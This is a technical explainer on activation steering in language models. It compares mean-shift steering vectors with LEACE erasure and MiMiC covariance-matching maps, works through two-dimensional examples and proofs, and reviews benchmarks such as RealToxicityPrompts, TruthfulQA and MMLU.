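# Steering language-model activations by matching means and covariances

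## Hidden activations, their averages and their spread

Activation steering methods change what a language model writes by editing its activations, the numbers it computes as it runs, while leaving its weights unchanged. A researcher collects texts with some unwanted property, such as insults, and texts without it, compares the model's activations on the two groups, and uses the difference to push the activations towards the second group whenever the model generates text. The methods differ in how much of the difference they use. The most common one adds one fixed vector, the difference between the two groups' average activations. *Representation Surgery* (Singh, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2024) derives an edit that also matches the first group's spread to the second's. *Controlling Language and Diffusion Models by Transporting Activations* (Rodríguez, Blaas and colleagues, 2024) rescales and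 shifts each number separately, and more recent methods sort the activations into clusters and edit each cluster differently. How much of the difference to use is still disputed. In *One Vector or Many?*, Makarov (2026) built a clustered edit that removed more toxicity than the single vector, but could not say how much of the gain came from treating tokens differently.

### From texts to clouds of points

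A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, every token has a list of numbers, often a few thousand entries long, called its activation or, in much of the literature, its hidden state. An activation can be pictured as a point in a space with one dimension per entry. In most current models, each layer adds its output to a running total called the residual stream, and steering methods often edit that total as it leaves a chosen layer. Later layers use the edited total as input, so a change in the middle of the stack can alter the next word.

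Fitting an edit requires a source group of texts that lack the wanted property (toxic comments, say) and a target group that have it (civil ones). Rodríguez and colleagues use hundreds of texts. Each text yields one activation per token, and since texts differ in length, most methods pool these activations into a single vector per text. If a text has two tokens with activations (1, 3) and (3, −1), averaging gives (2, 1), and taking the last token's activation gives (3, −1).

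Researchers disagree on how to pool the activations from a text's tokens. Rodríguez and colleagues average them, which they found more robust than the alternatives. Singh and colleagues use the last token, because in a model that reads from left to right, only that token's activation can depend on the whole text. *Sweep Less, Steer More* (Hundia, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) compares both methods with a third, which uses the position just before the response begins. One of Makarov's variants skips pooling and keeps up to 16 tokens of each text as separate points. Each method gives two clouds of points, one for each group.

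The edit itself happens during generation. A model writes one token at a time: it computes activations for the text so far, chooses a next token, appends it and starts again. Steering interrupts that computation at a chosen layer, replaces the activation h with an edited version, and lets the remaining layers carry on. For the single-vector edit, the mean shift, the replacement is

h → h + α(μ_T − μ_S),

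where μ_S and μ_T are the average activations of the source and target groups and α is the strength. At α = 1 the activation moves by exactly one difference of means; Hundia and colleagues try values from 1 to 10.

Papers also differ in which activations they edit. Makarov edits every position at the steered layer, in both the prompt and the generated text. To reduce toxicity, Singh and colleagues edit the last hidden layer at each generation step, but only when the activation is closer to the source mean than to the target mean. This kind of rule for choosing which activations to edit is called a gate.

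### Describing a cloud and moving it

Suppose a layer produces four activations with two coordinates each: (0, 1), (2, 1), (2, 3) and (4, 3). Averaging each coordinate gives their mean, (2, 2), and subtracting the mean from each activation gives the deviations (−2, −1), (0, −1), (0, 1) and (2, 1). The variance of a coordinate is its average squared deviation, which is 2 for the first coordinate and 1 for the second. The average product of the two deviations is 1, which is positive because the coordinates tend to rise together. The covariance matrix Σ has rows (2, 1) and (1, 1), with the variances on the diagonal and the average product in the other two positions. For a real layer, the matrix has as many rows and columns as the activation has coordinates.

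An affine map multiplies an activation h by a fixed matrix W and adds a fixed vector b, giving Wh + b. If W doubles only the first coordinate and b is (0, 3), the point (1, −1) goes to (2, 2). An affine map changes a group's mean from μ to Wμ + b and its covariance from Σ to WΣWᵀ, where ᵀ swaps rows and columns. The example map would give the four points above a mean of (4, 5) and a covariance with rows (8, 2) and (2, 1). In a mean shift, W is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged. The covariance then stays the same however long b is, because every point moves by the same vector.

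A linear classifier multiplies each coordinate by a weight, adds the results and compares the sum with a threshold. For example, if both weights are 1 and the threshold is 4, the classifier puts (4, 3) on one side because its sum is 7, and (0, 1) on the other because its sum is 1.

The second is the Gaussian distribution, or bell curve, which extends to many dimensions. In one dimension, with mean 0 and variance 1, about 68% of values fall between −1 and 1 and about 95% between −2 and 2. In several dimensions, points of equal density form ellipses or ellipsoids around the mean, and the covariance sets their width and tilt. The mean and covariance are central to this theory because they completely determine a Gaussian. Real activations need not be Gaussian, although Rodríguez and colleagues report that the distributions of single activations mostly have one peak.

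Optimal transport is the theory of turning one distribution into another with the least average movement, usually measured by the squared distance each point travels. For example, to move the values 0 and 1 onto 2 and 3, the best choice is to send 0 to 2 and 1 to 3, which gives an average squared distance of 4. Sending 0 to 3 and 1 to 2 would give an average of 5.

Makarov notes that the optimal transport map between two Gaussians with equal covariances is the mean shift, so there is reason to use a more elaborate map only when the covariances differ. There is some direct evidence that they do. Rodríguez and colleagues found that the standard deviation (the square root of the variance) of single activations in Gemma2-2B, a small open model from Google, differs between toxic and non-toxic sentences.

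### An example in two dimensions

Suppose a layer had only two coordinates and both groups were Gaussian. The source has mean (0, 0) and the identity matrix as its covariance, so each coordinate has variance 1 and the two vary independently. The target has mean (2, 0). Its coordinates also have variance 1, but the covariance between them is 0.8, so they usually rise and fall together. On a plot, the source points form a round cloud and the target points form a narrower one that slants upwards to the right.

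Now follow the source point (1, −1). The difference of means is (2, 0), so a mean shift sends the point to (3, −1). Measured with a ruler, nothing has changed: the point was 1.41 from the centre of its old group and it is 1.41 from the centre of the new one. But a ruler ignores the shape of the cloud. The Mahalanobis distance measures in units of the group's own spread:

d(h) = √[(h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ)],

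where Σ⁻¹ is the inverse of the covariance matrix. It shrinks distances along directions in which the group varies a lot and stretches them along directions in which it varies little. *Genesis Steering* (2026) uses the same quantity to describe how far an activation lies from the mean of its layer.

In the source, Σ is the identity, so the Mahalanobis distance is the ordinary distance, √(1 + 1) = 1.41. In the target, Σ⁻¹ has rows (2.78, −2.22) and (−2.22, 2.78). The deviation from the target mean is again (1, −1), so the distance is √10 = 3.16. It is larger because the deviation lies along the target's short axis, where the variance is only 0.2 (a standard deviation of 0.45), compared with 1.8 along the long axis.

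For a two-dimensional Gaussian, the share of points beyond distance d is e^(−d²/2). About 37% of the source lies farther out than 1.41, so (1, −1) was an ordinary source point. Only about 0.7% of the target lies farther out than 3.16, so the shift has moved the point into a sparse region of the target.

The shift leaves some other points nearer the centre than before. For example, it takes (1, 1) to (3, 1), which lies along the slant at a Mahalanobis distance of 1.05. On average, though, the shifted points are too far out. Their mean squared distance is 5.56, compared with 2 for the target's own points, and roughly one in six ends up at least as far out as (3, −1).

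Checking one coordinate at a time after the shift would not reveal this mismatch, because each coordinate has variance 1 in both groups. The discriminability index d′, which Hundia and colleagues use to choose a layer for steering, would not reveal it either. The index is the distance between the two means divided by the typical standard deviation along the line between them, and here it equals 2 whether the covariance between the coordinates is 0.8 or 0. It is still a good guide to layers. In multiple-choice tests on three models, steering at the layer with the highest d′ recovered a median of 83% of the best achievable improvement. This is evidence that spread along the shift matters, but the tests don't show whether spread in other directions does.

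Rodríguez and colleagues argue that it should. They say a constant shift can move activations outside the distribution they had during training, which can cause unwanted behaviour and weaken both the steering and the model's general performance. The example shows how activations can end up there. It doesn't show that the text gets worse, because later layers may work well even with an activation in a region where few normally fall. Only tests on real models can show whether the text gets worse.

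### What the tests record

Some of these tests measure whether the edit achieved its purpose, and others measure whether it damaged the model. Evidence that an edit worked means little without a test for damage. In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared 23 methods, including the mean shift, prompting and fine-tuning, on two Gemma models. Success and side effects generally increased together as they raised the strength.

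**Toxicity on RealToxicityPrompts** measures how readily a model produces offensive text when it continues sentence openings from the web. In *RealToxicityPrompts*, Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) cut 100,000 English sentences in half, let models continue the first halves, and scored the continuations with Perspective API, an automated service that estimates the probability that a text is toxic. They sampled 25 continuations per prompt and reported the highest score, averaged over prompts, and the share of prompts with at least one continuation scoring 0.5 or above. Singh and colleagues follow this scheme on 10,000 non-toxic prompts. Rodríguez and colleagues use 1,000 prompts and another classifier, and report the percentage of toxic continuations. The results for the unedited models are therefore not comparable: GPT-2 large has an average highest score of 0.39, while 4.17% of Gemma2-2B's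 continuations are toxic.

Gehman and colleagues warn that toxicity detectors like Perspective API overestimate toxicity in text that merely mentions a minority identity. On 100 passages written by GPT-2, their own judgements correlated with the API's scores at only 0.65. The API's last day of service is December 31, 2026, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye Perspective API*, call it the de facto standard for automated toxicity measurement. Once it shuts down, later edits will be hard to place on the scale that Singh and colleagues used.

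**TruthfulQA** (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) measures how well a model avoids falsehoods that many people believe. It has 817 questions in 38 categories, including a question about what happens if you crack your knuckles. Steering papers mostly use the multiple-choice form, which has two scores. MC1 is the share of questions on which the model gives the one correct option the highest probability, and MC2 is the share of probability it gives to all the true answers together. Rodríguez and colleagues try to raise these scores, while Yang and colleagues use them to check for side effects of steering towards something else.

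**MMLU** is the percentage of four-option exam questions, drawn from 57 subjects, that a model answers correctly. Random guessing scores 25%, and Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, estimate that experts would score about 89.8%. Steering researchers mainly use MMLU to check whether an edit has damaged the model. A lower score after the edit suggests that the model has lost some of its knowledge or its ability to use that knowledge.

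**Perplexity** measures how badly a model predicts a text. A perplexity of 8 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. Rodríguez and colleagues measure the edited model's perplexity on 20,000 Wikipedia sentences to test the model itself, and a separate model's perplexity on the edited model's output to test the quality of its writing. Singh and colleagues use only the second test. Low perplexity on generated text doesn't guarantee quality, since dull, repetitive text is easy to predict.

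**The gap in true positive rate** is how much more often a classifier recognises the correct label for one group of people than for another. De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019) introduced it in *Bias in Bios* for classifiers that predict a person's occupation from an online biography. They collected 397,340 biographies in 28 occupations. If a classifier recognises 90% of the female nurses and 70% of the male ones, the gap for nurses is 0.20. Singh and colleagues combine the gaps by squaring them, averaging over the occupations and taking the square root, so that a gap in favour of men in one occupation cannot cancel a gap in favour of women in another. Without any edit, their classifiers scored between 0.143 and 0.168, depending on the language model that supplied the activations.

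## The case for shifting the mean

Researchers were adding differences of means to activations before anyone had shown why that should be the right edit. Proofs from 2023 and 2024 establish that the mean shift is the smallest edit that makes the two groups' means equal, and that its direction is the safest one for someone who doesn't know how the model represents the concept.

### How the recipe took shape

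*Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models* (Subramani, Suresh and Peters, 2022) introduced the term "steering vector" for a vector that takes more work to compute than a difference of means. For each sentence, the researchers used gradient descent (many small adjustments that each improve a score) to find a vector that made GPT-2 write exactly that sentence when added to its activations. They then averaged the vectors for 100 positive and 100 negative Yelp reviews separately and subtracted one average from the other. Adding 1.5 times the result to the vector for "the desserts were very bland" made the model write that the desserts were very tasty.

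In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) computed a steering vector without searching for one. They ran a model on the words "Love" and "Hate", subtracted the "Hate" activations from the "Love" activations at one layer, multiplied the difference by a coefficient and added it to the activations of a new prompt. The model then continued the prompt "I hate you because" with a declaration of love. A vector computed from a single pair of prompts is noisy, though, because it also contains everything else that differs between the two.

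Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, used whole groups of true and false answers. They trained a linear classifier on each attention head, a part of a layer that carries information between tokens, and edited the 48 heads whose classifiers were most accurate. They tried moving activations along the classifier's weights and along the vector from the mean of the false answers to the mean of the true ones. The difference of means made LLaMA-7B more truthful than the classifier's weights did, so they used it in their other experiments. Because the edit adds the same vector every time, they could also build it into the model's bias terms, so that steering adds no computation at run time.

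The version that Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) describe in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* goes as follows. They wrote out each multiple-choice question twice, once with the answer letter that shows a behaviour (flattering the user, say) and once with the letter that doesn't. They ran the model on both versions, recorded the activations h⁺ and h⁻ at the answer letter, and averaged the differences over all N questions:

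v = (1/N) [(h₁⁺ − h₁⁻) + … + (h_N⁺ − h_N⁻)].

The average of the differences equals the difference of the averages, so v is μ_T − μ_S. Pairing the texts cancels whatever the two versions share, such as the topic of the question. It cancels the answer letter only if the answer showing the behaviour is labelled A as often as B. To choose a layer, they added and subtracted v at each layer separately. The effect was largest at layer 13 and its neighbours in the 7-billion-parameter model. They then added a multiple of v at every position after the user's prompt, keeping the multiples small because large ones made the text worse.

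The whole computation took less than five minutes on one graphics processor. Estimating a mean also needs little data. For activations with 4,096 coordinates, the mean has 4,096 entries to estimate, while the covariance matrix has about 8.4 million distinct entries. Li and colleagues found that adding more training questions soon stopped improving truthfulness.

### What equal means guarantee

At strength 1, a mean shift gives the source group the same mean as the target group. Suppose someone then tries to tell the groups apart using a linear score of the activation h, wᵀh + c, and guesses "target" when the score is high. A loss function turns each score into a penalty. Most loss functions used in practice are convex, which means that the average penalty for several scores is never lower than the penalty for their average. The activations are linearly guarded if, under every convex loss,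 no linear score has a lower average penalty than the best constant score. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) proved in *LEACE* that this holds exactly when the group means are equal, as they are after this shift.

If the source and target groups have equal means, a linear classifier does no better than a constant. Because the loss is convex, replacing every score with its group's average cannot increase the average loss. The average score is wᵀμ_S + c in the source group and wᵀμ_T + c in the target group, so when the means are equal, this replacement gives every activation the same score.

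Equal means are also necessary. Suppose the means differ, and start from the best constant score under cross-entropy, the standard loss for classification. If p is the share of target activations, the gradient of the average loss with respect to the weights w is

−p(1 − p)(μ_T − μ_S).

This isn't zero, so adding a small weight along the difference of means lowers the loss. The constant is therefore not the best linear score.

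The theorem does not cover classifiers that can draw curved boundaries. Belrose and colleagues defend this restriction by citing evidence that networks encode many features linearly. They also conjecture that guarding activations against every nonlinear classifier while preserving useful information is intractable without detailed knowledge of how the data arose.

### Erasing a concept and steering towards one

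Belrose and colleagues wanted to erase concepts, so that a classifier of occupations, for example, could not use a person's gender. Their edit is called LEACE, for least-squares concept erasure. For a concept with two values and an invertible covariance matrix, it is

h → h − Σ^½ P Σ^−½ (h − μ),

where μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of both groups taken together, and P is the orthogonal projection onto the line through Σ^−½(μ_T − μ_S). The edit subtracts the overall mean, rescales the activations so that they vary equally in every direction, and picks out the part that lies along the rescaled difference of means. It then undoes the rescaling and removes that part from the original activation. Of all the affine edits that make the group means equal without knowing which group an activation belongs to, this one has the smallest average squared change.

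Suppose the two groups in the two-dimensional example, with means (0, 0) and (2, 0), are equally large. Then μ is (1, 0) and Σ has rows (2, 0.4) and (0.4, 1). LEACE moves each point (x, y) to (1 + 0.4y, y), which puts both groups on the same slanted line. Setting x to 1 everywhere would also make the means equal, but it would discard the part of x that y predicts, so the average squared change would be 2, compared with 1.84 for LEACE. Singh and colleagues restate the LEACE formula with Σ^½ and Σ^−½ swapped. Taken literally, their version still makes the means equal, but the average squared change here would be 2.2.

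Erasure suits the occupation classifier but may not reduce toxicity, because a model that cannot distinguish toxic text from civil text is not necessarily more likely to write civil text. Singh and colleagues point out that it might even write toxic text more often. In the example, erasure moves the means of both groups to (1, 0), halfway between the original means, while steering moves the source mean to (2, 0), the target mean.

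Erasing a concept can make a model that depends on it much worse at predicting text. Belrose and colleagues removed linear information about parts of speech from the input to every layer of LLaMA-7B, and the model's prediction error rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text. Removing the same number of random directions left the error at 0.69, which shows that the model had been using the part-of-speech information.

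Knowing each activation's group makes a smaller erasing edit possible. Belrose derives this edit, called oracle LEACE, in a post for EleutherAI, the research group behind LEACE. With two equally large groups, it adds half the difference of means to each source activation and subtracts half from each target activation. The average squared change in the example is 1, compared with 1.84 for ordinary LEACE. The mean shift moves activations along the same line, but it moves the source group by the full difference and leaves the target group unchanged.

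The post warns that an edit of this kind can leave a trace of the label. Suppose every activation is a whole number and the target mean is 0.5 higher than the source mean. Adding 0.5 to every source value makes the means equal, but the source values now all end in .5 while the target values are still whole, so the two groups are easy to tell apart. In preliminary experiments, Belrose found that networks trained from scratch on activations edited with oracle LEACE often recovered the concept better than networks trained on the original activations. The danger is smaller in steering because the model's weights are frozen, so it can't learn to exploit the trace.

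### The smallest edit that makes the means equal

Consider every affine edit h → Wh + b that moves the source mean to μ_T and leaves the target group alone. Singh and colleagues proved, as their Proposition 4.1, that the mean shift has the smallest average squared change. They use Lagrange multipliers, but there is a shorter way. Write each source activation as h = μ_S + d, where d is its deviation from the mean. The condition on the means requires b = μ_T − Wμ_S, so the edit changes the activation by

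(Wh + b) − h = (μ_T − μ_S) + (W − I)d,

where I is the identity matrix. Now square the length of this change and average over the source group. The deviations average to zero, so the cross term disappears:

average squared change = ‖μ_T − μ_S‖² + average of ‖(W − I)d‖².

The difference of means is the same for every candidate edit, so only the term with W matters. That term can't be negative, and it is zero when W = I. The edit is then h + μ_T − μ_S, the mean shift. In the example, the mean shift moves every source point by 2, so the average squared change is 4.

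The result also holds for edits that are not affine. Any edit that moves the source mean to the target mean has an average displacement of μ_T − μ_S, and the average squared length of a set of vectors is never less than the squared length of their average. So no such edit has a smaller average squared change than adding μ_T − μ_S to every activation. The same reasoning works for the Mahalanobis distance, which measures distance in units of the group's spread.

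Whether W = I is the only solution depends on the source covariance Σ_S. The term with W is zero exactly when WΣ_S = Σ_S. If Σ_S has full rank, meaning that the source group varies in every direction, it has an inverse, and multiplying both sides by that inverse gives W = I. If there is some direction in which the source never varies, W can do anything in that direction at no cost. The solutions are then

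W = I + X(I − Q),

where X is any matrix and Q is the orthogonal projection onto the directions in which the source does vary. (Singh and colleagues print the two factors in the opposite order, which in general doesn't satisfy WΣ_S = Σ_S.)

For example, suppose all the source points lie on the horizontal axis. A matrix that multiplies the vertical coordinate by 100 doesn't move any of them, so it incurs no penalty, but it would move a new point just above the axis far away. This situation is common in practice. The activations of 500 texts vary in at most 499 directions around their mean, even if each activation has 4,000 coordinates. The mean shift is then only one of many solutions that fit the data equally well. Choosing W = I is still sensible because it avoids distorting directions the data give no information about, but this choice doesn't follow from the proposition.

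### A direction that cannot point the wrong way

The proposition assumes that the goal is to make the means equal. A separate argument starts from how the model uses the concept, and it helps explain why Li and colleagues got better results with the difference of means than with a classifier's weights.

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, found something similar when they edited how LLaMA-2 models treat true and false statements. They suggest this can happen when a model represents truth and some other feature along directions that aren't at right angles. If the other feature varies a lot among the statements, a classifier does best by tilting its weights away from the truth direction to reduce the interference. The difference of means isn't affected, provided the other feature is equally common among true and false statements, because the feature then averages out.

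Belrose generalises the point in an earlier post for EleutherAI. Suppose the later layers measure the concept with a linear score, βᵀh + c, where β is unknown. The labels may be imperfect because people labelled some popular misconceptions as true, or the model may track something that is only correlated with truth. The argument's only assumption about the model's score is that it predicts the labels better than a constant does, as measured by a convex loss that never penalises a score more for moving towards the correct label.

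Under that assumption, βᵀ(μ_T − μ_S) must be positive. Otherwise the model's score would be no higher on average in the target group than in the source group, and by the same averaging argument as before, the model would do no better than a constant. Conversely, any β for which this product is positive can beat a constant after suitable rescaling. The possible values of β therefore point in every direction on one side of the plane perpendicular to the difference of means.

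Adding a vector u of length 1 to an activation changes the model's score by βᵀu. If u points along the difference of means, this change is positive for every possible β. For any other u, some possible β makes the change negative.

In the example, linear discriminant analysis, a standard classifier that accounts for the spread of the groups, would give the two coordinates weights of 2.38 and −0.95. A step of length 1 along those weights is (0.93, −0.37). If the model's β were (1, 3), which is allowed because its dot product with (2, 0) is positive, that step would lower the model's score by about 0.2, while a step of the same length along the difference of means would raise it by 1.

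This argument is a strong reason to prefer the difference of means when little is known about the model, but it guarantees only the sign of the effect. If β is nearly perpendicular to the difference of means, the score may barely change. If β is known, steering along it is better because that changes the score most for a step of a given length. The argument also uses the true group means, while researchers have only estimates, and it fails if the later layers don't measure the concept linearly.

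### What the shift leaves behind

So the mean shift is optimal in that it makes the smallest average squared change to the activations of any edit that makes the means equal. Neither the size of the change nor the equality of the means measures the effect on the text the model writes. A short move in a direction to which later layers are sensitive can alter the text more than a long move in a direction that has little effect on them.

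Common practice also departs from the proposition's conditions. Panickssery and colleagues illustrate their method with multiples of 2 and −2, but the means match only at a strength of 1. At a strength of 2, the source mean in the example would land at (4, 0), overshooting the target mean by as much as it originally fell short. They also edit every position after the prompt, without a gate. Adding the same vector to both groups leaves the distance between them unchanged, so a linear classifier can separate them as well as before. Belrose's argument still holds in both cases because it concerns only the direction of the step.

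Even when all the conditions hold, the groups can still differ after the shift. In the example, both groups then have mean (2, 0). If we subtract that mean from every point and multiply each result's two coordinates, the product averages 0 in the shifted source group and 0.8 in the target group. It is positive for half of the shifted source points and about 80% of the target points, so guessing "target" when it is positive and "source" otherwise is right about 65% of the time. The later layers of a language model are nonlinear, so they could in principle detect a difference like this.

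A linear classifier can also pick up some of the remaining difference between source and target, because linear guardedness concerns convex losses, and the number of mistakes is not a convex loss. For example, a classifier that guesses "source" whenever the first centred coordinate exceeds the second by more than 0.9 is right about 59% of the time. The target cloud is narrow in that direction, so few of its points lie that far out.

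Makarov points out that the mean shift is the optimal transport map between Gaussians with equal covariances. This is because the shift turns one Gaussian into the other and, as already proved, no other edit can move the mean that far with a smaller average squared change. When the covariances differ, as they do in the example, the shift doesn't turn one distribution into the other.

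## The case for matching the mean and the covariance

After a mean shift, the source and target groups can still differ in spread, and a nonlinear classifier can use that difference to tell them apart. For this reason, Singh and colleagues match the covariance as well as the mean. Their method, MiMiC ("Minimally Modified Counterfactuals"), uses the affine map that gives the source group the target group's mean and covariance while changing the activations as little as possible. A counterfactual here is the activation a text would have had if it had belonged to the other group.

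### What a matching covariance rules out

With equal means, every linear score has the same average in both groups, which is why no linear score beats a constant under a convex loss. The same argument covers a larger family of classifiers once the covariances match too. Suppose a classifier may also use squares and products of coordinates, so that its score is hᵀAh + wᵀh + c for some matrix A. The average of this score over a group with mean μ and covariance Σ is

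tr(AΣ) + μᵀAμ + wᵀμ + c,

where tr, the trace, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Nothing about the group enters this expression except its mean and covariance. If the two groups agree on both, every quadratic score has the same average in each of them, and no quadratic score has a lower average penalty than the best constant.

In the two-dimensional example, the two groups still had a difference of this kind after the mean shift, in the average product of the two centred coordinates. Once the covariances match, that average is 0.8 in both groups.

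The guarantee does not extend beyond quadratic scores. Two groups can have the same mean and covariance even if one is lopsided and the other symmetric, and a classifier that uses cubes of the coordinates could detect the difference.

### The formula and its parts

According to Proposition 4.2 of Singh and colleagues, the map sends each source activation h to Wh + b, with

W = Σ_S^−½ (Σ_S^½ Σ_T Σ_S^½)^½ Σ_S^−½

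b = μ_T − Wμ_S,

and leaves target activations alone. Here Σ^½ is the symmetric matrix without negative eigenvalues whose square is Σ, and Σ^−½ is its inverse.

The vector b makes the means match. With this b, the edit is the same as μ_T + W(h − μ_S), which subtracts the source mean from h, multiplies the deviation by W, and adds the target mean.

The reshaping has three steps, which run from right to left in the formula:

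- Σ_S^−½ whitens the deviations. It removes the correlations between coordinates and gives every direction a variance of 1, so the covariance becomes the identity matrix.
- The middle factor stretches the whitened cloud, and the covariance becomes Σ_S^½ Σ_T Σ_S^½.
- The last Σ_S^−½ cancels the Σ_S^½ on each side of that product. The covariance is now Σ_T.

In one dimension, W is σ_T/σ_S, the ratio of the standard deviations. If the covariances are equal, the middle factor is Σ_S, so W is the identity and the map is the mean shift.

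*Concept Heterogeneity-aware Representation Steering* (2026) uses that last fact to justify mean shifts, which it says implicitly assume equal covariances. It adds that the full affine map becomes necessary when the covariances differ significantly. That is true if the aim is to turn one Gaussian into the other, but a mean shift is the smallest edit that makes the means equal, whatever the covariances are.

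The formula works only if Σ_S is invertible, which it isn't when there are fewer texts than coordinates. In that case, Singh (2025), in *Theoretical and Empirical Advances in Steering Neural Language Models*, adds a small number to each diagonal entry of Σ_S.

The map also takes more computation than a mean shift. Flamary, Lounici and Ferrari (2020), in *Concentration bounds for linear Monge mapping estimation and optimal transport domain adaptation*, note that the computation for the matrix roots and inverses grows with the cube of the number of coordinates. These are computed only once, but each edit then multiplies an activation by W. With 4,096 coordinates, this takes about 16.8 million multiplications, compared with 4,096 additions for a mean shift. That is still small compared with the computation a model with billions of weights already does.

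### Why this matrix and not another

Many matrices give the source group the target group's covariance. In one dimension, multiplying by w changes the variance from σ_S² to w²σ_S², so w can be either σ_T/σ_S or −σ_T/σ_S. The negative value also reverses the order of the group's activations.

In more dimensions the choice is infinite. The covariance after the edit is WΣ_SWᵀ, so the condition on W is

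WΣ_SWᵀ = Σ_T.

Define Q = Σ_T^−½ W Σ_S^½. The condition then says that QQᵀ = I, which means that Q is an orthogonal matrix, a rotation or reflection that preserves all lengths and angles. Solving for W gives

W = Σ_T^½ Q Σ_S^−½,

and every orthogonal Q yields a valid W. Bhatia, Jain and Lim (2017), in *On the Bures-Wasserstein distance between positive definite matrices*, start from the same freedom. It has a simple geometric explanation. Σ_S^−½ makes the source cloud equally wide in every direction, so turning or mirroring the cloud at that point has no effect on its covariance, and Σ_T^½ then gives it the target's shape.

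The requirement of least change settles which Q to use. As with the mean shift, write d for a source activation's deviation from its mean. The average squared change is ‖μ_T − μ_S‖² plus the average of ‖(W − I)d‖², and expanding the square gives

‖μ_T − μ_S‖² + tr Σ_S + tr Σ_T − 2 tr(WΣ_S).

Only the last term depends on Q, so the best Q makes tr(WΣ_S) as large as possible. Moving the first factor of a product to the end doesn't change its trace, so

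tr(WΣ_S) = tr(Σ_T^½ Q Σ_S^½) = tr(QA), where A = Σ_S^½ Σ_T^½.

Finding the orthogonal Q that maximises such a trace is the orthogonal Procrustes problem. Statisticians meet it when they rotate one set of points to fit another as closely as they can. The solution uses the polar decomposition, which writes any invertible matrix as A = PU, where U is orthogonal and P is symmetric with positive eigenvalues. Here

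P = (AAᵀ)^½ = (Σ_S^½ Σ_T Σ_S^½)^½,

which is the middle factor of the formula.

Let λ₁, λ₂ and so on be the eigenvalues of P, and let v₁, v₂ and so on be the corresponding eigenvectors, each of length 1. Then

tr(QA) = tr(UQP) = λ₁ v₁ᵀUQv₁ + λ₂ v₂ᵀUQv₂ + …

Since UQ preserves lengths, each product vᵢᵀUQvᵢ is at most 1, and it equals 1 only if UQ leaves vᵢ where it is. The sum is therefore largest when UQ is the identity, which means that Q = Uᵀ. From A = PU it follows that Σ_T^½Uᵀ = Σ_S^−½P, and substituting this into the expression for W gives

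W = Σ_S^−½ P Σ_S^−½,

which is the published formula.

Singh and colleagues' proof wrongly treats the problem as convex. W and −W both satisfy the covariance condition, but their midpoint, the zero matrix, does not. The formula still holds, by the argument above. Their closing remark that the constraints alone determine the solution is also wrong, because the constraints leave Q free. *MidSteer* (2026), a later framework for affine steering, does pose a convex problem, because it constrains how the edited activations covary with another variable, and that condition is linear in the matrix.

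A natural shortcut is to whiten the source and then apply Σ_T^½ directly, which sets Q = I. This gives the best map only when Σ_S^½Σ_T^½ is symmetric. Suppose the source has variances 4 and 1 with no correlation, and the target has the covariance from the running example, with variances of 1 and a covariance of 0.8. The shortcut then adds 1.63 to the average squared change, beyond the squared distance between the means. The best map adds 1.56, and its W has rows (0.478, 0.294) and (0.294, 0.809).

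### The two-dimensional example completed

In the running example the source covariance is the identity, so W is Σ_T^½. Its rows are (0.894, 0.447) and (0.447, 0.894), and b is (2, 0). W multiplies deviations along the target's slant by 1.342, the square root of the variance 1.8, and deviations perpendicular to it by 0.447, the square root of 0.2.

The source point (1, −1) lies across the slant. W shrinks it to (0.447, −0.447), and adding b takes it to (2.447, −0.447). Its Mahalanobis distance from the target mean is 1.41, the same as its distance from the source mean before the edit. The mean shift had left it at 3.16. The point (1, 1) goes to (3.342, 1.342), which is also at 1.41. The mean shift had left it too close to the centre, at 1.05.

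This is no accident of the example. If W satisfies the covariance condition, then Σ_T⁻¹ = (Wᵀ)⁻¹Σ_S⁻¹W⁻¹, so for every deviation d

(Wd)ᵀ Σ_T⁻¹ (Wd) = dᵀ Σ_S⁻¹ d.

The map places every source point exactly as far out in the target group as it was in its own. Rodríguez and colleagues object that constant shifts can push activations outside their usual distribution, and by this measure the map removes that problem.

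Matching the covariance as well as the mean adds little to the average squared change. The total is 4.42, of which 4 comes from shifting the mean and 0.42 from changing the spread.

Other choices of Q preserve the Mahalanobis distance just as well but cost more:

| Turn or reflection Q | Where (1, −1) goes | Average squared change |
|---|---|---|
| None | (2.447, −0.447) | 4.42 |
| Swap the two coordinates | (1.553, 0.447) | 6.21 |
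| Quarter turn anticlockwise | (3.342, 1.342) | 8.00 |
| Half turn | (1.553, 0.447) | 11.58 |

All four edits produce the target's mean and covariance. Because both groups in the example are Gaussian, all four also reproduce the entire target distribution, so no classifier could tell the edited source points from target points. But the edits send individual points to quite different places. If position along the slant corresponded to how formal a text was, the half turn would send the most formal insults to where the least formal civil comments lie.

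So a perfect match between groups doesn't determine how each activation is edited, and it isn't evidence that an edited activation still represents the text it came from. Any argument that the map produces counterfactuals rests on the requirement that it change activations as little as possible. *Adapted Optimal Transport between Filtered Gaussian Processes* (2026) describes the choice of Q in a way consistent with this. Each Q pairs the points of one Gaussian with the points of another, and the best Q gives the pairing that moves the points least.

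### The link to optimal transport

Singh and colleagues point out that their map was already known in optimal transport. When both groups are Gaussian, it is the map that turns one into the other with the least average squared movement, a result they credit to Knott and Smith (1984). The cost is

‖μ_T − μ_S‖² + tr Σ_S + tr Σ_T − 2 tr[(Σ_S^½ Σ_T Σ_S^½)^½].

The terms after the first sum to the squared Bures–Wasserstein distance between the two covariance matrices. In the example, both total variances are 2 and the last trace is 1.789, so this squared distance is 2 + 2 − 2 × 1.789 ≈ 0.42.

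By Brenier's theorem, the optimal map between two such distributions is the gradient of a convex function. If the map is linear, its matrix must be symmetric with no negative eigenvalues, so it stretches or shrinks the cloud along perpendicular axes without turning it. The other edits in the table could not have been optimal, because the matrix for the quarter turn isn't symmetric and those for the swap and the half turn have negative eigenvalues. *On Wasserstein distances for affine transformations of random vectors* (2023) notes that, surprisingly, rotating a distribution is not the optimal way to turn it into a rotated copy of itself.

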